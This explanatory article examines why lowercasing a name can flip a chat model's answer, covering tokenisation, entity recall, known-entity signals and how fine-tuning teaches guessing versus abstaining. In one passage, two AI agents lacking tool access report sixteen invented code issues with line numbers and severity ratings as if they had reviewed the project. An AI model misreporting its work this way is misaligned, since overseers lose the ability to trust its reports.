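# Why lowercasing a name can change a chat model's answer, and what this shows about overfitting and robustness

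## What happens when a chat model is asked about a lowercased name?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly computing which words are likely to come next. Chat models such as ChatGPT are language models that answer questions in ordinary language. Their answers sometimes depend on details of the question that a human reader would ignore, such as a typo, an extra space or a missing capital letter. Some users take this sensitivity as a sign of a fault in the model's training, usually overfitting.

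Suppose a user asks a chat model which role Marin Hinkle played in the American sitcom *Two and a Half Men*, and the model correctly answers Judith, the first wife of Alan Harper. The user then asks the same question with "marin hinkle" in lowercase, and the model just as confidently names a character who never appeared in the show. This example is hypothetical, and none of the user reports described below matches it exactly, though several closely resemble parts of it.

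Lowercasing a name is a surface change to a prompt (the text that the user sends). A surface change alters the prompt's wording, spelling, casing (its pattern of capitals and lowercase letters) or spacing, but leaves its meaning and correct answer the same. The invented character is a confabulation, a false answer stated as fact, which most writers call a hallucination. The Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research's *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, which concerns invented facts about microbes, defines it as a plausible and fully confident response that no real source supports. The model could instead have produced an abstention, a reply such as "I don't know."

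Language models process text as tokens rather than individual letters. *Creating Hallucinations*, a Brigham Young University teaching page, describes tokens as numerical representations of whole words, parts of words or longer pieces of text. A lowercased name may reach the model as different tokens from the capitalised one. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Setting a control called temperature to 0 makes the software always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures the software draws tokens at random, weighted by their probabilities, so the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong answer on the next. If the answer changes when the name is lowercased, the change may therefore be due to chance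 at a high temperature, but under greedy decoding it more likely comes from the changed prompt.

Developers build a chat model in two stages. They first train a base model, which learns only to predict text, and then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of helpful replies to users' messages. Overfitting occurs when a model fits its training examples so closely that it performs worse on new inputs. The hobbyists quoted below mostly mean benchmark overfitting, a narrower fault in which a model scores well on a public test because its makers adapted it to that test's particular questions or format. Brittleness is the tendency of a model's answers to change under surface changes to the input, such as lowercasing a name. It is not yet clear whether overfitting causes brittleness, and the two words are not interchangeable.

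### A changed text and a changed answer

The user report closest to a clean test of casing involves a country name. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share and discuss models, a user described asking Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model from the French company Mistral AI, for the capital of "France" and the capital of "france". Both outputs named Paris but continued differently. After the capitalised version, the model asked and answered the same question for the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. After the lowercase version, it wrote a short travel-guide passage mentioning the Seine and the Eiffel Tower, then a new question, in French, about the capital of "france".

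Both outputs gave the same answer, but the text after it differed a great deal. A base model has not been trained to reply and then stop, so comparing its whole outputs makes it seem more sensitive to lowercasing than it is on the fact being asked about. This is also a single pair of prompts, and the user's code set no temperature, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

Individual answers can also change while the total score barely moves. In *UPPERCASE IS ALL YOU NEED*, a half-joking paper with a real experiment, Andersson, Baudry and colleagues (2025) gave one of Google's Gemini models 163 short programming tasks, first in normal casing and then entirely in capitals, at temperature 0. The model solved 143 tasks in normal casing and 142 in capitals, and the researchers concluded that such models cope well with capitals. But it solved four tasks only in capitals and five only in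 normal casing, so the results differed on nine of the 163 tasks, or about 5.5%. Some of these differences may be noise, since the researchers ran each version once and a hosted model can vary slightly even at temperature 0. Programming tasks in capitals are also quite different from a person's name in lowercase.

Odd capitals often do no harm. In 2023 several articles claimed that they would confuse chat models. The Christian Science Monitor's *Humans, not chatbots, find capitalization tricky* tested this by asking ChatGPT for a "fUNny namE For a small cat", and ChatGPT suggested "Whisker-doodle" and gave a sensible reason. The article traced the claim to a computer science paper whose puzzles were much harder, because they had irrelevant capitalised words attached to the words of the question. The cat question is a weak test of factual recall, though, because it has no single correct answer.

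Casing can also cause a model to confabulate through its effect on ordinary software, without the model misreading anything. *LLMs are Probabilistic, Until They Aren't* (2026) describes how a developer set up two AI agents, which are models that can operate software tools, to check a project. The settings file listed the tools as "bash" and "grep", but the agent software accepted only "Bash" and "Grep". The agents reported sixteen issues with line numbers and severity ratings, all of them invented. After the developer corrected the capitals, the agents produced a report with real citations. Presumably the software had failed to match the lowercase names, so the agents couldn't read the code and wrote the report anyway. They did this even though the developer had included Anthropic's guidance on avoiding hallucinations. This is a strong example of models confabulating when they should have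 abstained, but it isn't evidence about how a model handles a lowercased name in a question.

### The misspelt question

The link between surface changes and overfitting is most direct in a complaint about spelling. In *Experiment26 Is Very Bad, As Is This By Extension*, a hobbyist tester criticises a group of models fine-tuned from Mistral AI's small 7-billion-parameter model (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). One of them, Experiment26, scored 76.7 on Hugging Face's public leaderboard, above much larger models. The tester thought its real level was about 66 to 68 and suspected that its makers had tuned it for the leaderboard, particularly for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

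One of the tester's questions was "Whhat comez ot of a cowz utor?" The last word could be "udder", which makes the answer milk, or "uterus", which makes it a calf. The tester reported that powerful models commonly gave both readings and nearly all other Mistral fine-tunes gave one. At temperature 0, Experiment26 wrote about gas. Dolphin, a further fine-tune of Experiment26, wrote about dung and its use as fertiliser. The tester concluded that the high-scoring models had come to favour responses that suit standard tests over the details of a user's prompt.

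The comparison across models is somewhat useful because the other models received the same misspelt words, but it is poor evidence of brittleness. The tester chose "utor" because it is ambiguous, so this is not strictly a surface change. The tester also reports no answers to a correctly spelt version, so we can't tell whether the spelling caused the two models to fail or whether they would have failed anyway. The two failures are not independent either, because Dolphin is built from Experiment26. Dolphin failed even though its leaderboard score was only 68.6, close to what the tester considered an honest figure. The tester admitted to adding the question mainly for fun.

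Dolphin's maker seems not to have addressed the substance of the tester's analysis. According to the tester, the maker closed the discussion almost at once and, when asked why, posted a meme that dismissed the analysis as opinion. The maker of another high-scoring fine-tune was more forthcoming. A tester called Phil337 reports in *An artificially high TruthfulQA, ironically, makes LLMs less truthful* that this model denied well-known facts about an actress's films and made up reasons for the denials. The maker could not reproduce this, but agreed that the model's TruthfulQA score of 78 was inflated, partly because people had merged in other models contaminated with test material. This admission is useful for judging the score but has no bearing on spelling or casing.

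Phil337 also took the complaint about Experiment26 to the leaderboard's own forum, in *Mistrals are flooding the top of the leaderboard*. In that thread, Phil337 specified greedy decoding and the same system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) for every model. Phil337 first suggested that the models' stubbornness kept contaminated data in place, but eventually blamed training text written by GPT-4, from which the small models had learned to correct people without having the knowledge to do it properly.

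### Invented actors and the charge of overfitting

Later discussions contain better-documented confabulations, nearly all in response to correctly capitalised questions. In *English tests and tasks are absurdly overfit*, phil111 asked InternLM3, a Chinese chat model with 8 billion parameters, which two actresses played Alan Harper's ex-wives in *Two and a Half Men*. The correct answer is Marin Hinkle and April Bowlby. At temperature 0, the model named Christina Applegate, who was never in the show, and said she played "Jenna Marquez", a character who does not exist. Because models also confabulate when names are capitalised, an invented answer to a lowercased question is evidence about casing only if the same model, on the same settings, answers the capitalised question correctly.

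phil111's case for overfitting rests on a mismatch. InternLM3 scored 76.1 on the English version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, against 71.1 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, yet seemed to know far less outside the exam's range. Another user's private test pointed the same way, with 17 points out of 100 for InternLM3 and 26 for Llama. A third user objected that phil111 had drawn sweeping conclusions from a few English questions, and thought skewed or contaminated training data likelier than cheating. phil111 then withdrew the word "cheating" but kept to the view that the makers had heavily favoured what the exam covers.

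In *This Mistral Small has FAR less knowledge than the last*, a discussion of the 24-billion-parameter chat model Mistral Small, phil111 argued that training on a narrow, heavily filtered collection of text leaves a model fewer ways to retrieve a fact. As a result, phil111 claimed, phrasing, spelling errors and system prompts damage its answers much more than they damage those of a model like GPT-4o. The hypothesis is reasonable, but phil111 offered no pairs of correct and misspelt questions to support it.

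In the same discussion, a Mistral AI employee did get the model to change its answer to the ex-wives question. With a general system prompt and a temperature of 0.15, the model named Patricia Heaton and April Bowlby, only one of whom was correct. With a system prompt presenting it as a film and television expert and a temperature of 0, it gave both names correctly. The employee inferred that the knowledge was in some sense still stored in the model. This test differs from lowercasing a name because the new prompt also told the model to reason step by step. The employee also conceded that nobody can keep adjusting a prompt until the right answer appears. The previous version of Mistral Small answered correctly every time.

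A sceptic in that discussion wrote that a model names the same capital of France whatever the prompt or settings, but its answers about a sitcom's minor cast can change. That fits the "france" case above and suggests that brittleness may depend on how well a model has learned a particular fact, as well as on how its makers trained it. phil111 had tried various system prompts and found that the overall score stayed about the same while the errors fell on different questions, much as in the programming experiment with capitals.

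A model's answer can also vary when the prompt stays the same. In *This LLM is hallucinating like crazy. Can someone verify these prompts?*, phil111's own copy of Ministral 8B, another Mistral AI model, attributed Meghan Trainor's song "Dear Future Husband" to Taylor Swift, while a copy on a public web page answered correctly. Other users suspected a bad file conversion, software that did not yet support the model's design, or training data with little popular culture. One of them then measured the converted model's coding score at 77.4, slightly above Mistral AI's published 76.8, so broken software is an unlikely cause, at least for short prompts.

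phil111's profile page shows that this one account opened the InternLM3, Mistral Small and Ministral discussions. Phil337 used the same sitcom question and made the same complaints, so the two accounts probably belong to one person. If so, most of this evidence comes from a single dedicated hobbyist, who tested small models, some of them in compressed copies, and had to guess at much of their training.

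Two developers reported trouble with models they had fine-tuned themselves, but neither tested whether overfitting made the model more sensitive to surface changes. In *PEFT based Fine Tuned model hallucinates values from the fine tuning training*, Pradeep1995 describes fine-tuning a Mistral model on 507 examples for 5,700 steps, which is more than eleven passes through the data even at one example per step. The model then inserted values from those examples into unrelated answers. Another user suspected overfitting, but neither of them tried a surface change. The second developer fine-tuned Llama 2 models on about 1,500 examples, with five passes, and found that adding a full stop or dropping a seemingly useless word sometimes changed the output completely. These models were brittle, but the developer gave no evidence that they were overfit and did not compare them with versions that had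 less training.

These reports leave two claims to test. The first is that changing only the casing of a name can turn a model's correct answer into a false one. The second is that this happens more often in overfit models than in well-fitted ones. Testing the second claim requires models that differ in how overfit they are and in as little else as possible.

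## Why is a lowercased name a different input to the model?

Before a chat model processes a message, a program called the tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list. The model receives only these numbers. A capital M and a small m are different characters, so "Marin Hinkle" and "marin hinkle" become different lists of numbers. Whether the answer also changes depends on how far the model's computation cancels that difference.

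### From letters to tokens

Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, a data-compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted for splitting words. The algorithm starts with single characters as its tokens. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a large sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats. Each join adds one entry to the vocabulary, and the developers decide how many joins to make. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the version in current use, which starts from bytes (the units in which computers store text). To encode new text, the tokeniser applies the same joins in the same order, so a word always produces the same tokens.

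Suppose a tiny sample of text contains "Paris" 90 times, "paris" twice and nothing else. Each pair of letters inside "aris" occurs 92 times, so the first three joins build "aris". The most common remaining pair is "P" with "aris", which occurs 90 times, and joining it makes "Paris" a single token. The pair "p" with "aris" occurs only twice. In a real vocabulary, thousands of more common pairs would be joined first, and the algorithm would probably stop before reaching this one, leaving "paris" as two tokens.

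Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, give an example from the tokeniser of Meta's Llama 2 7B. It splits "Hawaii" into two tokens ("Hawai" and "i") but "hawaii" into four ("ha", "w", "ai" and "i"). The token "Hawai" almost identifies the place by itself, whereas the four lowercase tokens are fragments that appear in many unrelated words.

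More common first names are also more likely to have a single token. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) checked first names against the vocabularies of 12 tokenisers. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a name's frequency went with 2.94 times the odds that at least one tokeniser had a single token for it. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with roughly half the odds. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) counted how often 608 first names appeared in Wikipedia and a large collection of books, and found that single-token names were more frequent on average. Neither study compared two casings of the same name. But "Hinkle" and "hinkle" are different strings to a tokeniser, and edited text almost never contains the second, so the lowercase form should usually be split into more tokens.

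Lowercasing doesn't split most ordinary words into more tokens, because they are common in lowercase. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, list "Running" and "running" as one token each in the tokenisers of Llama 3, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. When they lowercased entire test prompts, averaging about 202 tokens, the token count for Qwen2.5 fell by 0.06%. Putting everything in capitals raised it by 7.74%. Lowercasing therefore doesn't break up text in general, and the extra tokens are probably mostly in names and other words that writers normally capitalise.

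Even a word that stays in one piece gets a new number when it is lowercased. "The", "the" and "THE" are typically separate entries in a vocabulary, as *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026) points out, and each may have one version with a leading space and one without, which makes six forms of a single word. The numbers are arbitrary, so a model has to learn any connection between "The" and "the" from text. In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that between 35% and 46% of the entries in the vocabularies they examined, including those of GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, were near duplicates, which differ from another entry only in casing, spacing or a plural ending.

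### From tokens to a person, and from the person to a fact

Chat models are almost all transformers, a kind of neural network built as a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each token number selects a vector (a long list of numbers), and every layer adds two updates to that vector. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the step for token i at layer ℓ as

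x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here x is the token's vector, a is the update from attention, and m is the update from a small network called the MLP. Attention brings in information from the token itself and from earlier tokens in the prompt. The MLP works on one token at a time and adds information that training has associated with the vector's current contents. Since information flows only forwards through the text, the last token of a name is the first whose vector can combine information from the whole name.

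Several experiments indicate that the model combines the pieces of a name at its last token, in the early layers. Feucht and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify a token and its neighbors from that token's vector. At the last token of names and titles such as "Star Wars", the classifiers' accuracy fell sharply within the first layers of Llama 2 7B, both for the preceding tokens and for the last token itself. This did not happen at other tokens. They interpret the drop as a sign that the model replaces the separate pieces with a representation of the whole name.

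Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, directly tested whether models assemble words from their pieces. They took words that are normally single tokens, split them artificially, and checked whether the vector at the last piece came to resemble the vector of the intact word. In Llama 2 7B, it matched for more than 80% of words at the best layer, about halfway through the model. With typos (two letters swapped, one deleted or one added), the figure was about 40%. For words that the tokeniser always splits, they inserted the last piece's vector into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word. This succeeded 64% of the time at the best layers, but 22.6% of the words were never repeated correctly from any layer. The model clearly does assemble words from pieces, but not reliably for every word. The study did not test lowercasing.

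Where a word is split can matter more than how many pieces it is split into. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split the word "advanced" into two tokens in two different ways and fed each version to Llama 2 7B. The model made nearly the same next-token predictions for "ad" and "vanced" as for the intact word, including "technology". When given "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Across all the split words they tested, the model's top prediction matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time for the fifth of words it assembled best from their pieces, compared with 24% for the fifth it assembled worst.

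Busigin and Pinter swapped parts of the computation between good and bad splits and found that the model puts the pieces together in two steps. Attention first sends a weak signal from the earlier piece to the last one, and the MLP then combines that signal with the last piece. In Llama 2 7B, most of this happens in the second of 32 layers for two-piece words, and six-piece words take about four more layers. The two steps appeared in all twelve models they examined. The method requires an intact single-token version for comparison, so it excludes names that the tokeniser always splits, and it is still unknown whether those names go through the same steps.

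Geva and colleagues studied what happens after a model has combined the tokens of a name. They used about 1,200 factual prompts for each of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The early MLPs first add many related attributes to the vector at the subject's last token. For "Iron Man", the terms the researchers could read from this vector included Marvel, Avenger and Stark. Information about the relation, which is ownership in the Beats Music prompt, then moves to the end of the prompt. Finally, attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector. When the researchers blocked the end of the prompt from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%.

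The raw token vectors mostly lack facts about the subject. Geva and colleagues found that close to half of the 50 top-ranked terms in both models' enriched vectors were relevant to the subject. When they averaged the subject's raw token vectors instead, the share was about 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J. A more recent study, *Contrastive Projection* (2026), compared real names with invented ones that had the same number of tokens and appeared in the same sentence. Inside the model, "Tesla" was associated with alternating current and "Curie" with radioactivity, while the invented names were associated only with fragments of themselves. The number of tokens therefore can't explain the difference, which depends on whether the early layers can turn the tokens into a representation that includes facts about the subject.

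On this account, the model answers the sitcom question by assembling "Marin Hinkle" at the last token of the surname, enriching it with facts such as her role as Judith, and then extracting that role. In training, those facts appeared almost entirely next to the capitalised name. The lowercase tokens can lead to the same facts only if the early layers turn them into a similar vector. If the vector is only roughly similar, the enrichment should be weaker, and if assembly fails altogether, the model may do little better with the lowercased name than with an invented one. This is an inference, because none of these experiments followed a lowercased name through the layers.

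Schäfer and colleagues provide some indirect support. They gave a language model two copies of every token and chose between them at random throughout training, so the copies were interchangeable. The model did learn to connect them, but it needed about 17% more data to perform as well as a model without copies. The vectors of frequent copies became very similar, those of rare copies less so, and the model predicted rare tokens worst. Lowercase surnames are very rare tokens. However, when the researchers fine-tuned the model on one set of copies and tested it on the other, accuracy stayed at 71%, so a skill learned with one form can carry over fully to the other. The largest model in the study had 370 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

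A closer test varies only the name in a factual question. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, built one from Wikipedia redirects, the alternative titles that forward a reader to an article, and ran it on 13 models. One of these, the base model Pythia-12B, correctly gave Stan Coveleski's occupation as baseball player but answered "actor" when the name was spelled "Stan Covaleski". It gave J. M. Coetzee's birthplace correctly with and without the full stops. In a preliminary test of 14,489 pairs of names, covering many kinds of alternative name, Pythia-12B answered correctly with only one of the two names in 23.7% of pairs. That was the standard name in about 2,800 pairs and the alternative in 608.

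Changing the capitalisation seems to be one of the milder changes to a name. The 13 models were most consistent on spelling variants, which include accents, punctuation and alternative capitalisations, and much less consistent on aliases and abbreviations. Common errors, which include wrong capitals, misspellings and incorrect names, came in between. A fully lowercased "marin hinkle" would probably count as a common error, but Nishida and colleagues report results for that group as a whole, so the share of inconsistency due to casing is unknown.

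They also counted how often each written form appeared in the training text of ten of the models. Among alternative names, accuracy rose slightly with the frequency of the form, even after they controlled for how often the text mentioned the person under any name. The correlations were small, at 0.06 for Pythia-12B and 0.11 for the largest OLMo 2 model. When they dropped forms that appeared ten times or fewer, the correlation was no longer statistically significant in the Pythia models, but it remained significant in OLMo 2. The person's overall frequency still predicted accuracy in all ten models, so what a model learns under one name partly transfers to the others. If a model recalls less from a lowercased name, the difference is probably small for well-known people.

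### How a small shift produces a different answer

A slightly weaker route can still change the answer completely, because greedy decoding outputs only the winner. The final layer gives each token in the vocabulary a score, s. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to each score and dividing by the total. If only the correct token and one rival have a serious chance, the other tokens drop out and the formula becomes

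p(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(correct) − s(rival)))

The margin is the difference s(correct) − s(rival). Under greedy decoding, the model outputs the correct token whenever the margin is above zero, even slightly. A surface change moves both scores. If it pushes the margin below zero, the model outputs the rival token instead.

Suppose, for illustration, that after "Marin Hinkle" the correct token scores 4.0 and the first token of an invented character's name scores 3.7. The 0.3 margin gives the correct token a probability of 57% and the wrong token 43%. If lowercasing the name changes the scores to 3.7 and 3.8, the probabilities become 47.5% and 52.5%. At temperature 1, a user would have to repeat the question many times to notice this shift of less than ten percentage points. But greedy decoding always picks the token with the higher score, so the model switches from always giving the right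 name to always giving the wrong one. The rest of the reply then follows the wrong name, because each later token depends on those already written.

The same shift has no visible effect on the answer when the model has learned the fact well. With a margin of 3.0, a shift of 0.4 lowers the correct token's probability only from 95.3% to 93.1%. This would explain why Mistral-7B named Paris for both "France" and "france", and why answers about a sitcom's minor cast change much more easily.

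Flips should also occur in the other direction. If the rival is slightly ahead for the capitalised name, a shift of the same size can put the correct answer first. Nishida and colleagues found such cases. For example, Pythia-12B gave the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one when the question used his other name, Pepillo II. The programming experiment with capitals had the same pattern. A model may therefore have learned a fact even if it answers the lowercased question wrongly, and a right answer to the capitalised question does not show that it has learned the fact securely.

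### Models usually cope with unusual tokens

If a new sequence of tokens were enough to break recall, models would do very badly on text split in unusual ways. Zheng and colleagues tested this by keeping every letter of a prompt the same and changing only how the text was split into tokens. In one version they split the normal tokens further at random, and in another they split the whole prompt into single characters. The models' tokenisers would never produce either version, so the models had not been trained on such input. They tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks, including WikidataQA and TriviaQA, two short-answer tests of factual knowledge.

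| Chat model | Average performance kept, random splits | Average performance kept, single characters | WikidataQA score, normal → random splits | TriviaQA score, normal → random splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 81.2 → 73.6 | 70.0 → 69.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 78.6 → 66.2 | 76.6 → 66.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 73.2 → 44.4 | 70.0 → 47.8 |

Qwen lost only one point on TriviaQA when every question was split into fragments, but OLMo lost more than a third of its WikidataQA score. Models that scored higher to begin with also kept more of their performance, and finer splits generally lowered scores more than coarse ones. Lowercasing one name is a much smaller change because it alters only a few of the prompt's tokens.

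Some tasks even improved. Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits in threes from the right instead of the left. They also checked whether Llama could recover a word from an unusual split by asking it to repeat the word with any typos corrected. The chat model succeeded 92.0% of the time and its base model 90.8%. Yet when they asked which of two words contained a misspelling, one a real misspelling and the other a correctly spelt word in unusual pieces, both models did about as well as guessing. The models could identify the word but handled the odd split as though it were a spelling mistake. (The tolerance for whole prompts of this kind appears only after fine-tuning for chat.)

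These results rule out the simplest explanation, that a lowercased name fails because its tokens are unfamiliar. Individual answers could still flip while the average stays steady, because a small change is enough to flip an answer that has a small margin.

Lowercasing a name also removes its capitals, which stayed in the prompt however finely Zheng and colleagues split a name. In lowercase, "will" and "rose" lose the main sign that they are names rather than ordinary words, so the model has to rely on the surrounding text. Language models also use casing to predict text. When Schäfer and colleagues merged pairs such as "Now" and "now" into one token, their models became worse at predicting text, by about as much as if they had trained on 5 to 10% less data. Adding a marker to distinguish the merged forms eliminated this decline.

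## Why does the model invent an answer instead of saying it does not know?

When a chat model fails to recall a fact, it can continue the text with "I don't know" or with any of the plausible names. Greedy decoding picks the token that scores highest. If the first token of an invented name scores even slightly higher than the first token of "I don't know", the model writes the invented name, and the reply's wording doesn't show how small the margin was.

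The outcome therefore depends on whether anything in the model raises the score of a reply like "I don't know" when the model fails to recall the answer. Researchers have found signals that do this, and other experiments show how training can strengthen or weaken the tendency to abstain.

### Signals for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest. They then examined the vector at the last token of each name, where the model has combined the name's pieces.

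Such a vector mixes many kinds of information. To separate them, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few "latents". Each latent is a fixed direction that is active on some kinds of text and inactive on most others. For every latent they calculated

s(unknown) = f(unknown) − f(known)

where f is the share of names in each group on which the latent is active. A score near 1 means that the latent is active on nearly all unknown names and hardly any known ones. Reversing the subtraction finds latents for known names. The best latents of both kinds worked for all four types of name and lay in the middle layers. As a check, the researchers tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The latents for unknown names were active more often on these titles, and the latents for known names less often.

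One of their examples is close to a surface change. The latent for known names was active on "Michael Jordan", and the latent for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan", so one extra letter in a very famous name switched the signal. This is only one example, though, and a misspelled name could belong to a different person, which is much less likely for a lowercased name.

To find out whether the signals affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added a latent's direction to the vector while the chat model processed a question:

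x(new) = x + α·d

Here d is the direction and α sets how strongly it is added. The researchers asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown names, and it refused some of them without any intervention. Adding the direction for unknown names raised refusals to almost 100% for every type of name, while adding the direction for known names lowered them slightly. When the researchers changed the model's weights so that it could no longer write the "unknown" direction into its vectors, refusals fell sharply. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about an invented player called Wilson Brown, but made up an answer when the "known" direction was added.

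The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama. The push was also strong, at about twice the normal length of the vector, so the experiment shows that the signal can affect the model's behavior but not how much it usually does. The latents came from the base model but still controlled refusals in the chat model. Apparently, the base model already distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and fine-tuning connects that distinction to declining to answer.

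Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and signals for a familiar name switch that default off. This happens for Michael Jordan but not for the fictitious "Michael Batkin". When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the refusal pathway and activated the known-name signals for Batkin, the model confidently hallucinated, according to Sify's *AI hallucinations are a lie*. The study examined particular prompts, so it gives no rate to compare with the one from the 100 questions put to Gemma.

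The same Anthropic paper includes a confabulation that occurred without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. Anthropic attributes this to the name being familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, even though the model lacked the specific fact. I find this the most useful case for understanding lowercased names, because recognising a person is different from knowing a particular fact about them.

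A model may also give an answer despite holding some information that it is likely to be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues studied an earlier Gemma chat model with 2 billion parameters, using only questions that it had answered. They found a latent that tended to be more active before wrong answers, measured on the tokens between the question and the reply. When one wrong and one right answer were picked at random, the latent was more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. *Abstention geometry* found a related gap in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which clearly represents whether a question has an answer, but separately from its tendency to abstain.

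Asking the model directly doesn't solve the problem. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

### Two predictions for a lowercased name

These experiments suggest two outcomes when a user lowercases a name. If the early layers no longer recognise "marin hinkle", the signal for unknown names should become active and the model should say more often that it does not know. If the early layers still recognise the actress but the later layers fail to retrieve her role, the signal for known names should stop the model from saying it does not know, while the correct answer is no longer the most likely one. The model should then invent an answer, much as Claude did about Karpathy.

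The second outcome matches the invented sitcom character, and the model may often still recognise a name after a change as mild as lowercasing. If the person is very famous, it should usually still recall the fact too. If the person is very obscure, it would have failed even with the capitalised name. Confabulations caused by lowercasing should therefore be most common for people the model has learned a moderate amount about, although this is an inference.

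Recognition and retrieval are not fully independent, which complicates the first prediction. Ferrando and colleagues found that the parts of the attention mechanism that extract facts attend less to unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced this attention even for known names. Failing to recognise a lowercased name could therefore push the model towards abstaining and also prevent it from retrieving a fact it would otherwise have retrieved. If the push towards abstaining is weak, the model could still invent an answer.

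A model can also take a name to mean the wrong thing. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (*To Know or Not To Know?*, 2024) tested six chat models on 49 names that can refer to a company or to something else, such as Apple, Amazon and Boeing. Every model could describe both meanings when asked about each. The researchers then asked for a property that fits only one meaning, such as a date of birth. The models chose the right meaning 80.0% of the time, rising to 90.5% when the prompt also stated the type of thing. Without that hint, they did better on the meaning they favoured (85.4%) than on the other (74.5%).

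A common error was giving a company's founding date as a person's date of birth. The model can state the wrong date confidently even if it has learned the right one. Sedova and colleagues did not vary casing, but similar mix-ups could affect lowercased names that are also ordinary words, such as "rose". This seems less likely with "marin hinkle", which has no common second meaning.

The main experiments by Ferrando and colleagues did not test the two main predictions by changing the case of names, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. A direct test would take capitalised names that a model answers questions about correctly, lowercase them, and record the reply and the known-name signal. If the predictions are right, the model should abstain mostly when the signal drops, and invent answers mostly when the signal stays high but the answer changes.

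### How fine-tuning teaches a model to guess

When a model does not recognise a name, it says it does not know only if it has learned to do so. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) examines how fine-tuning creates or prevents this habit, mainly in Llama 2 7B.

Their explanation starts with the fine-tuning examples. Some ask about things that the base model already knows, so it can learn to use its stored associations. Others ask about unfamiliar things, and nothing in the question helps the model find the answer. It can still reduce its training error by learning a "blind guess" that works as well as possible on average:

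P(guess) = the P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ)

Kang and colleagues proposed that when a user asks about something unfamiliar, the model falls back on the guess that gives the lowest total error on the unfamiliar examples in its training data. This guess is the same for every unfamiliar question. The error for each example compares the guess with that example's training signal, such as its target answer.

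The first test used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. One model's training set had the correct answers to unfamiliar questions spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other model's training set, half of those answers were B and half were C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second model's approached half B and half C. The training sets differed only in their unfamiliar examples, so those examples must have caused the difference.

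For TriviaQA, the researchers measured unfamiliarity by sampling 12 answers from the base model and counting the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned three models:

- The first learned the correct answer to every question. It gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- The second learned to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more as questions became less familiar.
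- The third saw just as many "I don't know" replies, but attached to random questions. Its tendency to abstain did not depend on how familiar a question was.

Simply adding abstentions to the training data is therefore not enough. They have to be attached to questions that the particular model can't answer.

Kang and colleagues got a similar result with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of example answers. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one cost 3. If the model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns on average

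2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

In one version, abstaining lost 3 points, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess could never do worse than an abstention. In the other, abstaining earned 0, so a guess had a higher expected score only if its chance of being correct was above 60%. On unfamiliar questions, the first version produced random guesses and the second produced abstentions.

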